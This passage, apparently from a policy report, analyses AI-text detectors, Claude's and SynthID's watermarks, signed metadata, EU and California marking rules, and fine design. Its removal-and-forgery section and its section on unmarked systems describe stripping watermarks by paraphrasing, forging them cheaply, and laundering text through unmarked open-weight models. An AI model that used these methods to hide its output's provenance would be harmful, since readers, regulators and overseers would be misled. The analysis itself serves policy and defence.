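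Pangram showed a similar weakness. Its false-positive rate was very low, but it missed 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites and 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's. People can download Muse-Glimmer, the hardest model to detect, and run it privately, leaving no record with any provider. Pangram's developer withdrew the tested version of the detector on 30 September 2026, soon after the researchers had finished, so even a recent error rate may describe a product nobody can use any more.

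Nakajima and Mizuno studied abstracts from one journal and one way of rewriting them, so the percentages may not carry over to other texts. The sudden failures are harder to attribute to these limits, because they also appeared with a simpler detector and with different prompts.

### Errors that fall on particular groups

An average error rate can hide a much higher rate for some people. In the best-known example, from 2023, Liang and colleagues tested the detectors of the time on essays by non-native English writers, and the detectors labelled more than half of them AI-generated, as Bloomberg recounts. A likely reason is that people writing in a second language often use common words and simple constructions, which a statistical detector treats as signs of machine writing.

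Newer commercial detectors may have largely overcome this problem. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) examined nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme, about half of them submitted before ChatGPT could have affected them. They found no evidence of a higher false-positive rate for international applicants or for those who had taken an English-language test. However, these applicants were applying to a demanding course taught in English, so the result may not hold for people with weaker English.

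Non-native writers could still face more false accusations, because they have more reason to polish or translate their work with AI, and detectors sometimes mistake polished and translated text for fully AI-generated text. This can happen where a rule allows such help, even if the detector treats everyone's unaided writing equally.

Other groups may also be at risk. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* reports that texts with more academic vocabulary and longer words tend to get higher AI scores, with correlations of roughly 0.3. This might harm people who write formally, but the correlations could also arise because AI models use such words more often. Originality.ai wrongly flagged 10% of the fiction in Epoch AI's test but only 1% of the blog posts. For Xu and colleagues' code detector, the false-positive rate in the worst-affected programming language was about ten times the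 average.

Miss rates also vary by field. Pangram missed 45% of the AI-rewritten abstracts in health sciences and 27% of those in social sciences. A journal using Pangram in both fields would enforce the same rule more strictly against social scientists.

### How hard detection could become

Sadasivan and colleagues also proved a limit that applies to every detector and depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) defines TV as the largest difference, across all collections of possible texts, between the probability that an AI text belongs to the collection and the probability that a human text does. A collection could be, for example, all texts containing a certain phrase. TV is 0 if human and AI writing follow identical patterns and 1 if they never overlap.

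The texts that a detector flags are one such collection. Its detection rate therefore cannot exceed its false-positive rate by more than TV. Averaging this ceiling over all possible false-positive rates gives the limit on AUROC:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If TV is 0.2, the best possible detector has an AUROC of 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68, and no detector with a false-positive rate of 1% could catch more than 21% of AI texts. For comparison, when Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge which essays AI had written, the officers' AUROC was 0.70, treating GPTZero's labels as correct.

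Sadasivan and colleagues argue that TV will shrink as models get better at imitating people, and they found that it was smaller for larger versions of GPT-2, an early language model. The same inequality can be used to check how far TV has shrunk, because a detector's results imply a minimum TV. Catching 99.9% of AI texts at a false-positive rate of 1% requires a TV of at least about 0.99. Nakajima and Mizuno's detectors typically did this well on models included in their training, and even for Muse-Glimmer, a specially trained detector caught 97.4%. So the new models' abstracts were still very different from human ones, and the older detectors failed because they had not been trained to recognize the differences.

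The theorem is better read as a warning about what could happen than as an explanation of today's errors. Total variation distance (TV) also depends on the texts compared. Someone who gets a model to imitate one author is trying to make the model's text statistically closer to that author's, and Epoch AI's imitations were harder to detect than plain AI text.

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) accepts the theorem but argues that it is too pessimistic, because an investigator may have more than one text. Suppose a weak test flags 60% of AI posts and 40% of human posts, the best possible at that false-positive rate with a TV of 0.2. The test is nearly useless for a single post. But an investigator who has 100 independent posts from each account, and flags an account when the test flags more than half of its posts, will catch about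 97% of AI accounts and wrongly flag fewer than 2% of human ones.

Chakraborty and colleagues show that the total variation (TV) distance between two collections of texts approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of texts grows. The number needed for a given AUROC rises roughly with 1/TV², where TV is the distance for a single text, so halving that distance quadruples the number of texts needed. Longer texts also help because they contain more evidence.

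A regulator may have enough material when it investigates a suspected bot account, a website that publishes hundreds of articles or a seller with thousands of product reviews. It usually won't when it has only one job application, one video or one patch from a stranger. The simple version of the argument also depends on all the texts coming from the same kind of source. If an account's owner writes some posts and generates others with AI, the evidence is weaker, and proving that AI wrote many of the posts does not prove that it wrote any particular one.

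### One flag or many

Repeated checks can also increase the share of people wrongly flagged, depending on how an authority combines the results. In Isley and colleagues' data for 2021, before ChatGPT's release, Pangram wrongly labelled 1.6% of essays "AI" or "mixed". Each applicant submitted about five essays, and 7.2% of applicants had at least one wrongly flagged. Counting only the label "AI" reduced these figures to 0.1% of essays and 0.4% of applicants.

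At Turnitin's stated false-positive rate of 0.51%, an honest student who submits 40 essays during a degree has nearly a one in five chance of at least one false flag, if errors occur independently. Checking an essay with several detectors also raises the risk if a single flag is enough for an accusation. Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 detectors, each with a false-positive rate of 1%, and found that 11.9% of human-written abstracts were wrongly flagged by at least one.

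Authorities can reduce this risk by requiring several flags. In 2026 NeurIPS rejected 178 papers from one of its tracks after Pangram checked each paper in short sections and flagged a large share of those sections. Saha and colleagues consider it improbable that a merely polished paper would have more than half its sections flagged if errors in different sections are independent, but they add that an author's personal style could cause the same error repeatedly. In the admissions data, false flags were spread across applicants almost as widely as independent errors would have been, which is reassuring but comes from a single programme. Where errors do cluster, fewer honest people will be accused, but those who are may have several flags against them that seem to confirm one another.

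## Marks that AI providers must add

A forensic detector has to infer from a finished item whether AI was involved, but the provider knows this as soon as its system produces a paragraph or a picture. The EU and California now require providers to record AI's involvement by building marks into the output.

An employer's wage report goes straight to the tax office, but a mark stays in the text or picture, which is held by someone who may want to hide where it came from. The mark's value depends on how well it survives what that person does to the content, and on whether they could have used a system that adds no mark.

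### How a text watermark works

At many points in a text, a language model could use any of several tokens (words or parts of words) equally well. Normally a random number settles the choice. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the company's Claude models use a secret key for this instead. The method is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, and it descends from a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. A simplified version has four steps:

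1. The model reaches a point where two words, such as "surprising" and "unexpected", are equally good.
2. The software combines the key with the last few words of the text and computes a label, 0 or 1, for each candidate. Without the key the labels look like coin tosses, and they change whenever the preceding words change.
3. If only one candidate has the label 1, the model uses it. If the labels are the same, the model picks at random.
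4. Later, someone who holds the key goes through the finished text, recomputes every word's label and counts the 1s.

People who don't know the key use words labelled 1 about half the time. When the model can freely choose between two words, it does so three quarters of the time, because at least one of the two is labelled 1 in three cases out of four. Neither "surprising" nor "unexpected" becomes more common overall, because the labels favour each one after different phrases. According to Anthropic, Google DeepMind found no statistically significant difference between users' ratings of marked and unmarked answers from its Gemini model.

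Sometimes only one next word is right, and the model must use it whatever its label. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called *Principia*", that word is "Mathematica". Such words are labeled 1 only half the time, so they add noise to the count but no signal.

Suppose the key holder accepts wrongly flagging about 1% of human texts. A 200-word human text has 100 words labelled 1 on average, and only about 1% of such texts reach 117 by chance, so the key holder sets the threshold at 117. The table applies the same 1% standard to five invented examples of the model's text.

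| Text written by the model | Words with a free choice | Expected number of 1s | Threshold | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay of 200 words | 160 | 140 | 117 | Over 99% |
| Reply of 40 words | 32 | 28 | 28 | 57% |
| Factual summary of 200 words | 40 | 110 | 117 | 17% |
| Code of 200 words | 10 | 102.5 | 117 | 2% |
| Factual report of 2,000 words | 400 | 1,100 | 1,053 | 98% |

Real systems compute several labels for each word to get more evidence from each choice, but they are still weak on short texts and code. A watermark is easier to detect in longer text because the signal grows in proportion to the number of words, while chance variation grows only with the square root of that number. Code is difficult because swapping one term for another usually breaks the program. Anthropic notes that code generally carries less of the watermark than other text, with comments as the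 main exception. A watermark would therefore seldom have settled the Linux maintainers' disputes over short patches, even if EU law did not exempt source code from marking.

For ordinary prose, a watermark has a large advantage over a forensic detector. Its false-positive rate can be calculated like the odds of coin tosses, without a sample of human writing. The rate should be the same for native and non-native speakers, and a new model with an unfamiliar vocabulary does not change it. The key holder can also make it extremely small. For a 500-word essay with 400 free choices, a threshold of 304 would wrongly flag fewer than one human text in a million and still catch nearly every unedited AI essay. This calculation assumes that the human writer has not quoted or copied marked text.

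### Signed metadata

Images, recordings and documents can also carry signed metadata, a short record attached to the file. Under the C2PA standard, which camera makers also use for authentic photographs, the provider signs the record with a private cryptographic key. Anyone can check the signature using public information, and the check fails if somebody has altered the record or the content it describes.

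This test needs no statistical threshold, and the record can state which system made the file, when, and what it changed. But the record is easy to lose. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists format conversion, re-saving and screenshots among the causes. Someone who sends a friend a screenshot of a picture removes the record without meaning to. Text pasted into a web form cannot carry the record either, though a watermark survives copying and pasting because it is in the words themselves.

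### What the EU requires

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers to mark their systems' outputs and make them detectable as AI-made. Their technical solutions must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable", as far as this is technically feasible. In its guidelines, the European Commission treats marking and detection as separate obligations, so a provider that adds marks but offers no way to detect them breaks the law. Cost can count in a provider's favour, but technical feasibility is an objective standard that does not depend on the provider's resources. Very short outputs, such as single words and captions, are exempt, and so is strictly technical material that stays inside a company.

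The Act does not prescribe a technique, but providers can follow a voluntary code that the European Commission released on 10 June 2026 (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). Signing it gives a provider a recognised way to demonstrate compliance. In *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues concluded that in most cases no single technique is good enough, and they set the following minimum.

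| Output | Signed metadata | Hidden watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Audio, images and video | Yes | Yes |
| Text inside a file such as a PDF or Word document | Yes | Yes, unless very short |
| Free-form text of 200 tokens or more | No, because it cannot carry any | Yes |
| Free-form text under 200 tokens | No | No |

Two hundred tokens is roughly 150 English words. Bontcheva and colleagues chose this threshold because current methods achieve "at least a basic level of reliability" at that length, and they expect the threshold to fall as methods improve. Many product reviews, social media posts and email replies are shorter, so a person could fill a website with AI-written reviews that no provider had to mark.

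Signatories must also offer a free detection tool, although a provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who use it very heavily. The tool must report whether its answer is based on metadata, a watermark or something else. On request, it must issue a digitally signed result with a timestamp and a code that identifies the exact content tested. A journal or a court could use that document as evidence without seeing the key, so the requirement helps others verify a fact that the provider can observe.

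For free-form text, though, providers may restrict the detector to verified experts such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and educational organisations because, according to Bontcheva and colleagues, results for text can be misleading or have low confidence. The restriction limits the casual accusations that Masnick fears and makes it harder for people to check whether they have removed a mark. It also prevents ordinary readers from checking an article, even though the purpose of the duty, according to the Commission's guidelines, is to let people distinguish AI content from other content. The Code treats the restriction as temporary.

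The Code makes forensic detection optional because its drafters did not consider it mature enough to meet the Act's requirements. The standard has to cover images and deliberate evasion as well as unedited prose, on which Pangram has done well.

### How good the marks have to be

Commitment 3 of the Code deals with quality. Reliability means telling marked content from other content when nobody has altered it. Signatories must measure their error rates on varied samples, including material from outside their own systems, and check how accuracy changes with length and subject. Robustness means that detection still works after alterations, including ordinary ones such as compression, cropping, screenshots, paraphrasing, and translation into another language and back. Providers must separately test resistance to people who deliberately copy, remove or tamper with marks.

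The Code sets no maximum error rate, and providers test against internal benchmarks until recognised ones exist. The requirements apply to a provider's marks as a whole, and only "to the extent technically feasible". A provider whose text watermark rarely survives paraphrasing could therefore still comply if nobody knows how to build a better one. This flexibility is reasonable while the technology is changing, but a regulator cannot infer from compliance that a provider's marks are good enough to support a penalty.

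Regulators can enforce the providers' duty to mark AI output without guessing where an item came from. An inspector can open an account, generate a thousand texts and pictures, and count how many of these known AI items the provider's own detector recognises. No comparable test exists for a rule that requires users to disclose AI use, which is probably the strongest reason for putting the duty on providers.

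A harder problem is that an investigator with a text of unknown origin doesn't know whose detector to use. Each provider has its own key, so Claude's detector cannot recognise text from another company's model. The Code gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to adopt a common solution, such as a shared detector or a public signpost in the content indicating which detector to use.

Until then, investigators may have to try many detectors, and each one adds to the chance of a false positive. The European Commission lists 95 signatories to the section for providers. If 95 detectors each had a false-positive rate of 1%, and their errors were independent, a human-written text would have a 62% chance of being flagged by at least one. At a rate of one in 10,000, the chance would be about 1%. Watermark detectors can reach such low rates on long texts, but only with high thresholds, which make them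 more likely to miss edited text.

Providers could also log everything their systems produce and let investigators search the log. This would be the closest equivalent to the employer's wage report. A log does not depend on a hidden pattern in the words, so it would also work for code and short answers, but it would miss text that the user had thoroughly reworded. The Code allows logging as a supplement to marks but not as a substitute, and it creates no general duty to retain prompts or monitor users. Privacy is a strong reason for that choice, because a searchable archive of what people asked AI to write would include medical letters and journalists' drafts.

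### Start dates

The EU marking duty began on 2 August 2026. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* notes that providers do not have to mark material generated before that date. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply.

These dates complicate investigations because plain text does not show when it was generated. An unmarked article published in 2027 could be human work or lawfully unmarked AI text that its publisher generated in July 2026. The problem will shrink as old drafts become outdated, but it may last for years in essays and fiction that don't refer to anything recent.

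### California

California's AI Transparency Act took effect in August 2026, and the legislature rewrote much of it within weeks. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes the amending law, SB 1000, which took effect on 30 September. The Act had applied only to providers with more than a million monthly users or visitors. It now covers anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California, with some exemptions, including a temporary one for assistive technology.

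| | EU (Article 50(2) and the Code) | California (after SB 1000) |
|---|---|---|
| Media | Text, images, audio and video | Images, audio and video |
| Information in the mark | AI-generated or manipulated; further detail encouraged | Provider, system and version, time, unique identifier, and whether AI created or altered the content |
| Durability | Robust, as far as technically feasible | Permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as technically feasible |
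| Small changes | Exempts standard editing | Exempts minor modifications such as cropping, resizing and colour changes |
| Detection tool | Free, but providers may restrict the one for free-form text | Free, with reasonable limits to prevent malicious use |

The California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* quotes the chairs of the group that drafted the Code's rules for providers, who described those rules as aligned with California's. They are aligned for pictures and sound, but California does not require marks in text, where they are least reliable. Its list of small changes is also more mechanical than the EU's test of meaning, style and intent. A software company can more easily tell whether its program cropped a photograph than whether an edit changed the photograph's meaning.

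SB 1000 also replaced the original "AI detection tool" with a "disclosure verification tool". The new name is more accurate because the absence of a mark does not prove that a person made the picture.

### Claude's rollout

Anthropic has explained its marks in unusual detail. It announced them in August 2026 and at first promised them only for new models, with older ones to follow. By early December, it listed 19 models whose text carries the watermark, from the newest back to Claude Opus 3. The watermark is present in text from Anthropic's chat and programming products, and from supported models accessed through Amazon, Google or Microsoft's cloud services. It applies worldwide because the company has no durable way to limit it by region, so an EU rule also affects work that American students hand in.

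For six of the older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how the model chooses among likely words. The Code normally calls for both signed metadata and a watermark. Image files carry signed metadata, but neither of Anthropic's two explanations describes a watermark for them. The United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* points out that the announcement doesn't cover audio or video, because Claude does not natively generate either.

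Anyone can use a free checker for the signed metadata. The text detector is in private preview, open to the kinds of expert bodies named in the Code and to some companies that must verify marks on their own Claude output. Anthropic plans to widen access. Its explanations do not include a detection rate or false-positive rate for the watermark, so a university with access could not tell from them how much weight to give a positive result.

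Communications staff were among the first to worry about the mark. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that teams who use Claude only to clean up, translate or format a press release could give it an AI signature. Whether a cleaned-up release tests positive depends on how much Claude changes. If Claude corrects thirty words in a release of a thousand, only those thirty can carry the signal, and Anthropic accepts that this may be too little to detect. If it rewrites every sentence for clarity, the release will probably test positive, even though every fact and argument came from the staff.

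Claude chooses every word of a translation, so the result carries a watermark. The Commission's July guidelines exempt translation from the marking duty, so Claude marks some text that EU law does not require anyone to mark. This is practical for a provider, because watermarking everything is simpler than judging whether each request counts as standard editing. But it means that an official who finds the watermark in an article cannot conclude that the text was "AI-generated" in the Act's sense.

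Some subscribers cancelled over the watermark, and developers soon published tools to remove it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic's AI watermark has already spawned tools to remove it*, reports that the entrepreneur Guillaume Meyer wrote the most popular one in about five hours. Within days it had more than 14,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, and American searches for "AI watermark remover" rose 60% in a week. These figures measure interest in removal, not whether it works. Meyer's tool tries to remove the watermark by rewording the text, but does not guarantee success. Meyer supports content attribution but objects that this method "treats authorship as a binary thing", much as Masnick does.

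The Code bars its signatories from selling or promoting tools designed to circumvent the marks, but independent developers have not signed it. A wider ban would be hard to draft because general-purpose rewriting tools have many innocent uses.

### Google and OpenAI

Google and OpenAI have both signed the provider section of the Code. In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, Massin (2026), who heads Google's public policy work with the EU institutions, states that Google uses SynthID, its family of watermarks, together with C2PA metadata. Massin also lists OpenAI, Apple, Nvidia and others as partners in spreading interoperable watermarking built on SynthID, but does not specify which OpenAI products use it or whether it covers ChatGPT's text.

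If the largest providers settle on one family of watermarks, investigators will have fewer detectors to consult. The companies would still need a shared detection service or a way to direct investigators to the right detector, since Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text with its own key. But with a shared method, a weakness found in one company's marks may also affect the others.

Google signed with reservations. Massin argues that overlapping AI labels and legal disclosures could make it harder for people to get the context they need. This concern applies more to visible labels, which are mostly the user's responsibility, than to hidden marks, which people see only if they run a test.

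### Removal and forgery

Anthropic expects light editing to leave some of the watermark in place and a complete rewrite to remove it. Sadasivan and colleagues tested repeated paraphrasing on an early text watermark as well as on forensic detectors. Paraphrasing cut the watermark's detection rate from nearly 100% to about 10%, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Neither that experiment nor the forgery research described below tested Claude's watermark, so the rates may not apply to it.

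Raschka points out in *Claude text watermarking* that removing a mark can make the text worse, because someone without the key doesn't know which words carry the signal and so has to change many of them. A student may accept slightly clumsier prose to avoid detection, but a company with a carefully worded legal notice may not.

Editing also means that whoever sets the threshold must choose between catching more AI texts and flagging fewer human ones. Suppose rewriting the 500-word essay described earlier leaves only 100 of its 400 free choices intact. A threshold of 304 almost never flags a human text, but it would catch only about one such essay in 200. A threshold of 277 would catch nearly half of them, but it would also flag almost 1% of human texts. A regulator that wants to punish people needs the stricter threshold, so it will miss most of those who took some trouble to avoid detection.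 A researcher who only wants to estimate how common AI text is can use the looser one and correct for the errors.

Forgery is discussed less in public debate but is worse for the person accused. If outsiders can imitate a watermark, they can make a rival's genuine statement test as AI-written, and the low odds of a chance match no longer protect anyone. *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (Jovanović, Staab and Vechev, 2024) reported removing and forging the marks of leading schemes for under $50, with an average success rate above 80%. An authority should therefore let an accused person challenge a positive result with drafts or other evidence, however low the detector's official false-positive rate. A signed result from the provider does not help, because it certifies only what the detector found.

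A digital signature is much harder to forge if the signing key stays secret. A company can guard a key on its own servers, but not inside software that runs on a customer's computer, where the customer may be able to extract it. Signatures from such software therefore deserve less trust. Bontcheva and colleagues recognise this problem and relax the key-security requirement for local installations.

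### Systems that add no mark

Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model. Whoever runs the model also controls the software that chooses each word. Raschka notes that this kind of watermarking happens at that stage and requires no retraining. The user can therefore run the same model without the watermark. Developers can try to train a watermark into the parameters, but a user who can retrain the model may be able to weaken that too.

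The law still covers some of these uses. A company that builds a public chatbot on an open-weight model becomes the provider of that chatbot and has to mark its output, whatever the original developer did. The Code encourages model developers to add watermarks at the model level. For open-source systems, though, signatories need only advise users in the documentation not to remove metadata marks. Bontcheva and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can guarantee downstream compliance.

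California goes further by regulating distribution. From 1 January 2027, under amendments passed in 2025, platforms that host generative AI systems must not knowingly offer ones that lack the required disclosures (Mayer Brown, 2025). These platforms include websites where Californians can download a model's weights, according to the National Law Review. The rule therefore applies to a few large, visible sites instead of millions of users. It does not cover copies that people have already downloaded, or language models that produce only text, which the Act leaves out.

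SB 1000 added a procedure for businesses that license a system and then disable its marks. A provider that knows of this has 72 hours to end the licence or send a notice, and the licensee then has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it. If the licensee does neither, or fails to report back, the provider must inform the state's Attorney General. Providers have no duty to look for violations, so a provider that doesn't check on its licensees will rarely have any to report.

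Some companies may also ignore the rules. The well-known signatories that the European Commission highlights include Meta, Microsoft and Mistral, but not xAI or any Chinese developer. A provider that has not signed must still obey Article 50(2) if it serves the EU market, and may well do so in its own way. The rules are harder to enforce against a small foreign service with no European office, which could attract customers because its output carries no marks.

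Unmarked systems leave a wider gap than their market share suggests. Someone can have a leading model write a report and then have an unmarked model rephrase it, which Raschka identifies as one way to lose the watermark. Paraphrasing a report well is much easier than writing one, so the person can avoid the mark with little loss of quality.

Defenders of marking can reply that most people will not try to evade it. Someone who generates a fake product photograph in a popular app and posts it unaltered leaves a mark that the platform can find. Marks also let honest companies sort their own files and researchers study how AI content spreads. These benefits require only that many users stay with the default. Marks are less useful to an authority pursuing deliberate fraud, because the people it most wants to catch have the strongest reason to use a system that doesn't add them.

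### What a mark proves

Investigators will often get either a positive result or no result, and the two differ greatly in value.

| | Mark found | No mark found |
|---|---|---|
| Text watermark | A model using that provider's key probably chose some of the words, unless somebody forged the pattern | The text may be human, or from another provider, an older model or an unmarked system; it may also be too short, too factual or too heavily edited |
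| Signed metadata | Someone with access to the signing key signed this file, and nobody has altered the signed content since | The file may never have had a record, or may have lost it in a screenshot or conversion |

Suppose AI wrote 300 of 1,000 long essays, 60% of those 300 carry a detectable watermark, and the test wrongly flags one human essay in 1,000. The test will flag 180 AI essays and about one human essay, so more than 99% of its positive results will be correct. AI wrote 120 of the 819 essays that the test does not flag, or about 15%. A negative result therefore lowers the probability that AI wrote an essay from 30% to about 15%, which is far from ruling it out.

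If half of the students whose essays carried marks switch to a system that doesn't add them, about 99% of positive results will still be correct, but AI will have written 23% of the essays without a mark. Evasion mainly makes negative results less reliable. A publisher that treats the absence of a mark as proof of human authorship would be making a serious mistake, and would be wrong more often as more people learn to avoid marks.

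Even a correct positive result leaves much of a typical case unproved. Anthropic confirms that its watermark cannot distinguish drafting from heavy editing, a limit the four ethicists described. If a journal bans AI drafting but permits AI editing, a positive result gives the editor grounds to ask the author for earlier drafts, but does not show that the author broke the rule. The watermark also contains nothing that identifies a user, an organisation or a conversation, so it does not reveal who posted a marked text anonymously.

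## Whether larger fines can make up for weak detection

A regulator that misses most hidden AI use could try to compensate by imposing much larger fines on the few people it catches.

### The case for rare, heavy fines

In 1968, the economist Gary Becker made the modern case for using larger fines to make up for weak detection. His article, *Crime and Punishment* (reprinted as Becker 1974), treats an offence as an ordinary choice. People offend when they expect to gain more from doing so than from the alternatives. Someone who cares only about average gains and losses sees no difference between a 10% chance of a €1,000 fine and a 1% chance of a €10,000 fine, since both cost €100 on average. The second policy is cheaper for the state because it has to find and convict far fewer people. If offenders are indifferent to risk or dislike it, Becker's reasoning leads to very rare detection and very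 high fines.

In *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, Polinsky and Shavell (2005) conclude that a fine should equal the harm divided by the chance that the offender will have to pay it. If the authority can also choose how much to spend on detection, and people are indifferent to risk, the best fine equals the offender's entire wealth. They note that many scholars find this result unrealistic, and much of their survey explains why real fines should be lower.

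Their formula bases the fine on the harm to let people go ahead when they gain more than others lose. Lawmakers who require AI labels usually want everyone to comply. To achieve that, a fine has to outweigh what the offender gains, even if the harm is smaller.

### Two break-even conditions

Let *b* be the gain from breaking the rule, *a* the probability that the authority audits an item, *t* the test's detection rate, *s* its false-positive rate and *f* the fine. Suppose for now that every flagged violation leads to a fine and that people care only about their average gain or loss.

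Under a labelling duty, someone who has used AI can label the work or hide the fact. Labelling brings no gain and no fine. Hiding brings *b*, but the author pays *f* if an audit takes place and the test catches the AI use, which happens with probability *at*. Hiding is therefore worth *b* − *atf* on average, and it pays when

*b* > *atf*.

The false-positive rate does not appear because an honest AI user applies a label, which removes the risk of a fine.

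Under a ban, *b* is the gain from using AI at all, and the honest choice is to work without it. That choice carries a risk, since an audit can wrongly flag human work. A person who uses AI expects *b* − *atf*, and a person who does not expects −*asf*. AI use pays when the first amount is larger, which simplifies to

*b* > *a*(*t* − *s*)*f*.

A fine deters AI use only to the extent that a test flags AI work more often than human work. If the test flagged both equally often, no fine would discourage AI use, because people would face the same expected fine whether or not they used AI.

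Ivan Png drew attention to this effect in 1986. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, restate the result that convicting one more innocent person weakens deterrence as much as acquitting one more guilty person. They also report two objections. Isaac Ehrlich pointed out that the public may mistake a wrongful conviction for a correct one and be deterred by it. Henrik Lando argued that a wrongful conviction does not weaken deterrence when a crime happened and the authorities blamed the wrong person, because people run that risk whether or not they commit crimes themselves.

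Lando's objection applies little to AI detectors. When a detector wrongly flags a human essay, the mistake is about whether any violation took place, and the author could have avoided the flag only by labelling the essay or not publishing it. Ehrlich's point may hold for a while, but probably not once people who were wrongly fined begin to publish their drafts.

### From €33,000 to €400,000

Suppose an author gains €1,000 by hiding AI use, the authority audits 5% of items, and its test detects AI use 60% of the time. The author then has a 3% chance of being fined (5% × 60%), so the fine must be about €33,000 (€1,000 / 0.03) to cancel the gain. If the author uses a rewriting tool that cuts the detection rate to 5%, the chance falls to 0.25% and the fine must be €400,000.

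| | Detection rate 60% | Detection rate 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Fine needed under a labelling duty | €33,333 | €400,000 |
| Fine needed under a ban | €33,898 | €500,000 |
| Expected wrongful fine for a human author, labelling duty | €17 | €200 |
| Expected wrongful fine for a human author, ban | €17 | €250 |

If a regulator checks 5% of texts with a test that catches 60% of unedited text, it must set the fine at €33,333 to make the expected fine €1,000. A fine this large gives people a reason to edit. Someone who cuts the test's detection rate to 5% lowers their expected fine to €83, so they would gain by spending up to €917 on evasion, and some removal tools are free. Polinsky and Shavell mention this response as one reason why the size of a fine and the chance of detection are not independent.

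The last two rows concern people who never used AI. At a fine of €400,000, a human author has a 5% chance of being audited and, if audited, a 1% chance of being falsely flagged, so the expected loss is €200 per item published. The labelling duty treats this author worse than an AI user who labels, because the AI user does not risk a fine in an audit.

The human author can get the same protection by labelling the work as AI-made. If the label would cost *L* in lost sales and reputation, and nobody punishes authors for labelling human work, the author is better off with the false label when *L* < *asf*. Putting in the smallest fine that deters AI users, *b*/(*at*), gives

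*L* < *b* × *s*/*t*.

Authors prefer the false label only if they would lose less than €17 when the detection rate is 60%, or less than €200 when it is 5%. An author who would lose the full €1,000 still leaves the work unlabelled, so the false labels would come from people whose audiences care least about AI. Polinsky and Shavell describe the same behaviour in other fields, where people take excessive precautions to avoid being wrongly found at fault.

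This last condition does not depend on the audit rate. If the authority audits ten times as often, it needs a fine only a tenth as large, and the expected wrongful fine stays at €200. Only a lower ratio of false positives to detections reduces it. For the average specialised image detector that Yu and colleagues tested, the expected wrongful fine would be about €420.

### What people can pay and what the law allows

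People cannot pay a fine larger than what they have. A freelance illustrator with €20,000 in savings faces an expected fine of at most €600 when the chance of paying is 3%, so hiding AI use is still profitable. Fining the client or employer helps, since they usually have more money and can supervise the work. Polinsky and Shavell recommend this when the offender could not pay, but it does not deter people who work for themselves.

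Authorities also fail to collect much of the money they impose in fines. *How to Punish a Corporation*, a review of research on corporate penalties, puts collection rates well below 50% across enforcement agencies, with the US Department of Justice collecting only 4%. If an authority collects half of its fines, the €33,333 fine has to double to have the same effect, but doubling it does not help if the other half went unpaid because the firms did not have the money.

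The law often caps fines below the offender's wealth. Article 99 of the AI Act caps fines for breaches of the marking and labelling duties at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones. An advertising agency with a turnover of €500,000 therefore risks at most €15,000, less than half the fine the example requires even before accounting for evasion. The cap would allow a €400,000 fine only for companies with a turnover above about €13 million.

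The Act also requires penalties to be proportionate. A court might accept a €400,000 fine for a fake video meant to swing an election, but probably not for an unlabelled advertisement that misled few people. Proportionate penalties also serve an economic purpose, which Polinsky and Shavell call marginal deterrence. If every unlabelled item carries the maximum fine, someone who has already decided to break the rule has no reason to choose a harmless violation over a damaging one.

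### Risk-averse authors and reluctant courts

A human author faces a one in 2,000 chance of losing €400,000, and the average loss of €200 is a poor measure of that risk. Suppose the author owns €500,000 and, as economists often assume, gets the same increase in well-being from each doubling of wealth. That author would pay about €400 to avoid the risk, twice the average loss, and would accept an AI label that cost that much.

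Risk aversion also makes heavy fines more frightening to violators, which is part of Becker's case for them. But Polinsky and Shavell point out that people who obey a rule often far outnumber those who break it, so protecting the innocent from wrongful fines can justify a much lower fine. Rizzolli and Stanca add that under risk aversion, Png's two errors no longer weaken deterrence equally. An innocent person who is fined has no illegal gain to offset the loss, so each wrongful fine reduces the appeal of obeying the law more than each missed offender increases the appeal of breaking it.

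They tested this in two laboratory experiments where participants could steal from one another under different error rates. Both kinds of error led to more theft, and wrongful punishment had the larger effect. The difference disappeared when they held the expected benefit of stealing constant, so ordinary risk aversion seems to explain it without outrage at injustice. The result applies most directly to bans, where people who obey the rule can still be falsely flagged.

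The analysis so far has assumed that every flag leads to a fine. Becker recognised that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when punishments are very high, and weak evidence that a text is AI-written makes this worse. Suppose an audit covers 1,000 unlabelled texts, 100 of them AI-written. With a detection rate of 60%, the test flags 60 of those and 9 human texts, so 87% of its flags are correct. If evasion cuts the detection rate to 5%, the test flags 5 AI texts and the same 9 human ones, so only 36% of its flags are correct. The regulator therefore needs the €400,000 fine when most of the people it accuses are innocent.

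If *q* is the chance that a court upholds a flag, hiding AI use is worthwhile when *b* > *atqf*. A regulator gains nothing by doubling the fine if courts respond by upholding half as many flags. Courts can lower the false-positive rate by requiring further evidence, but they will then also acquit more people who did hide their AI use.

### Certainty and severity

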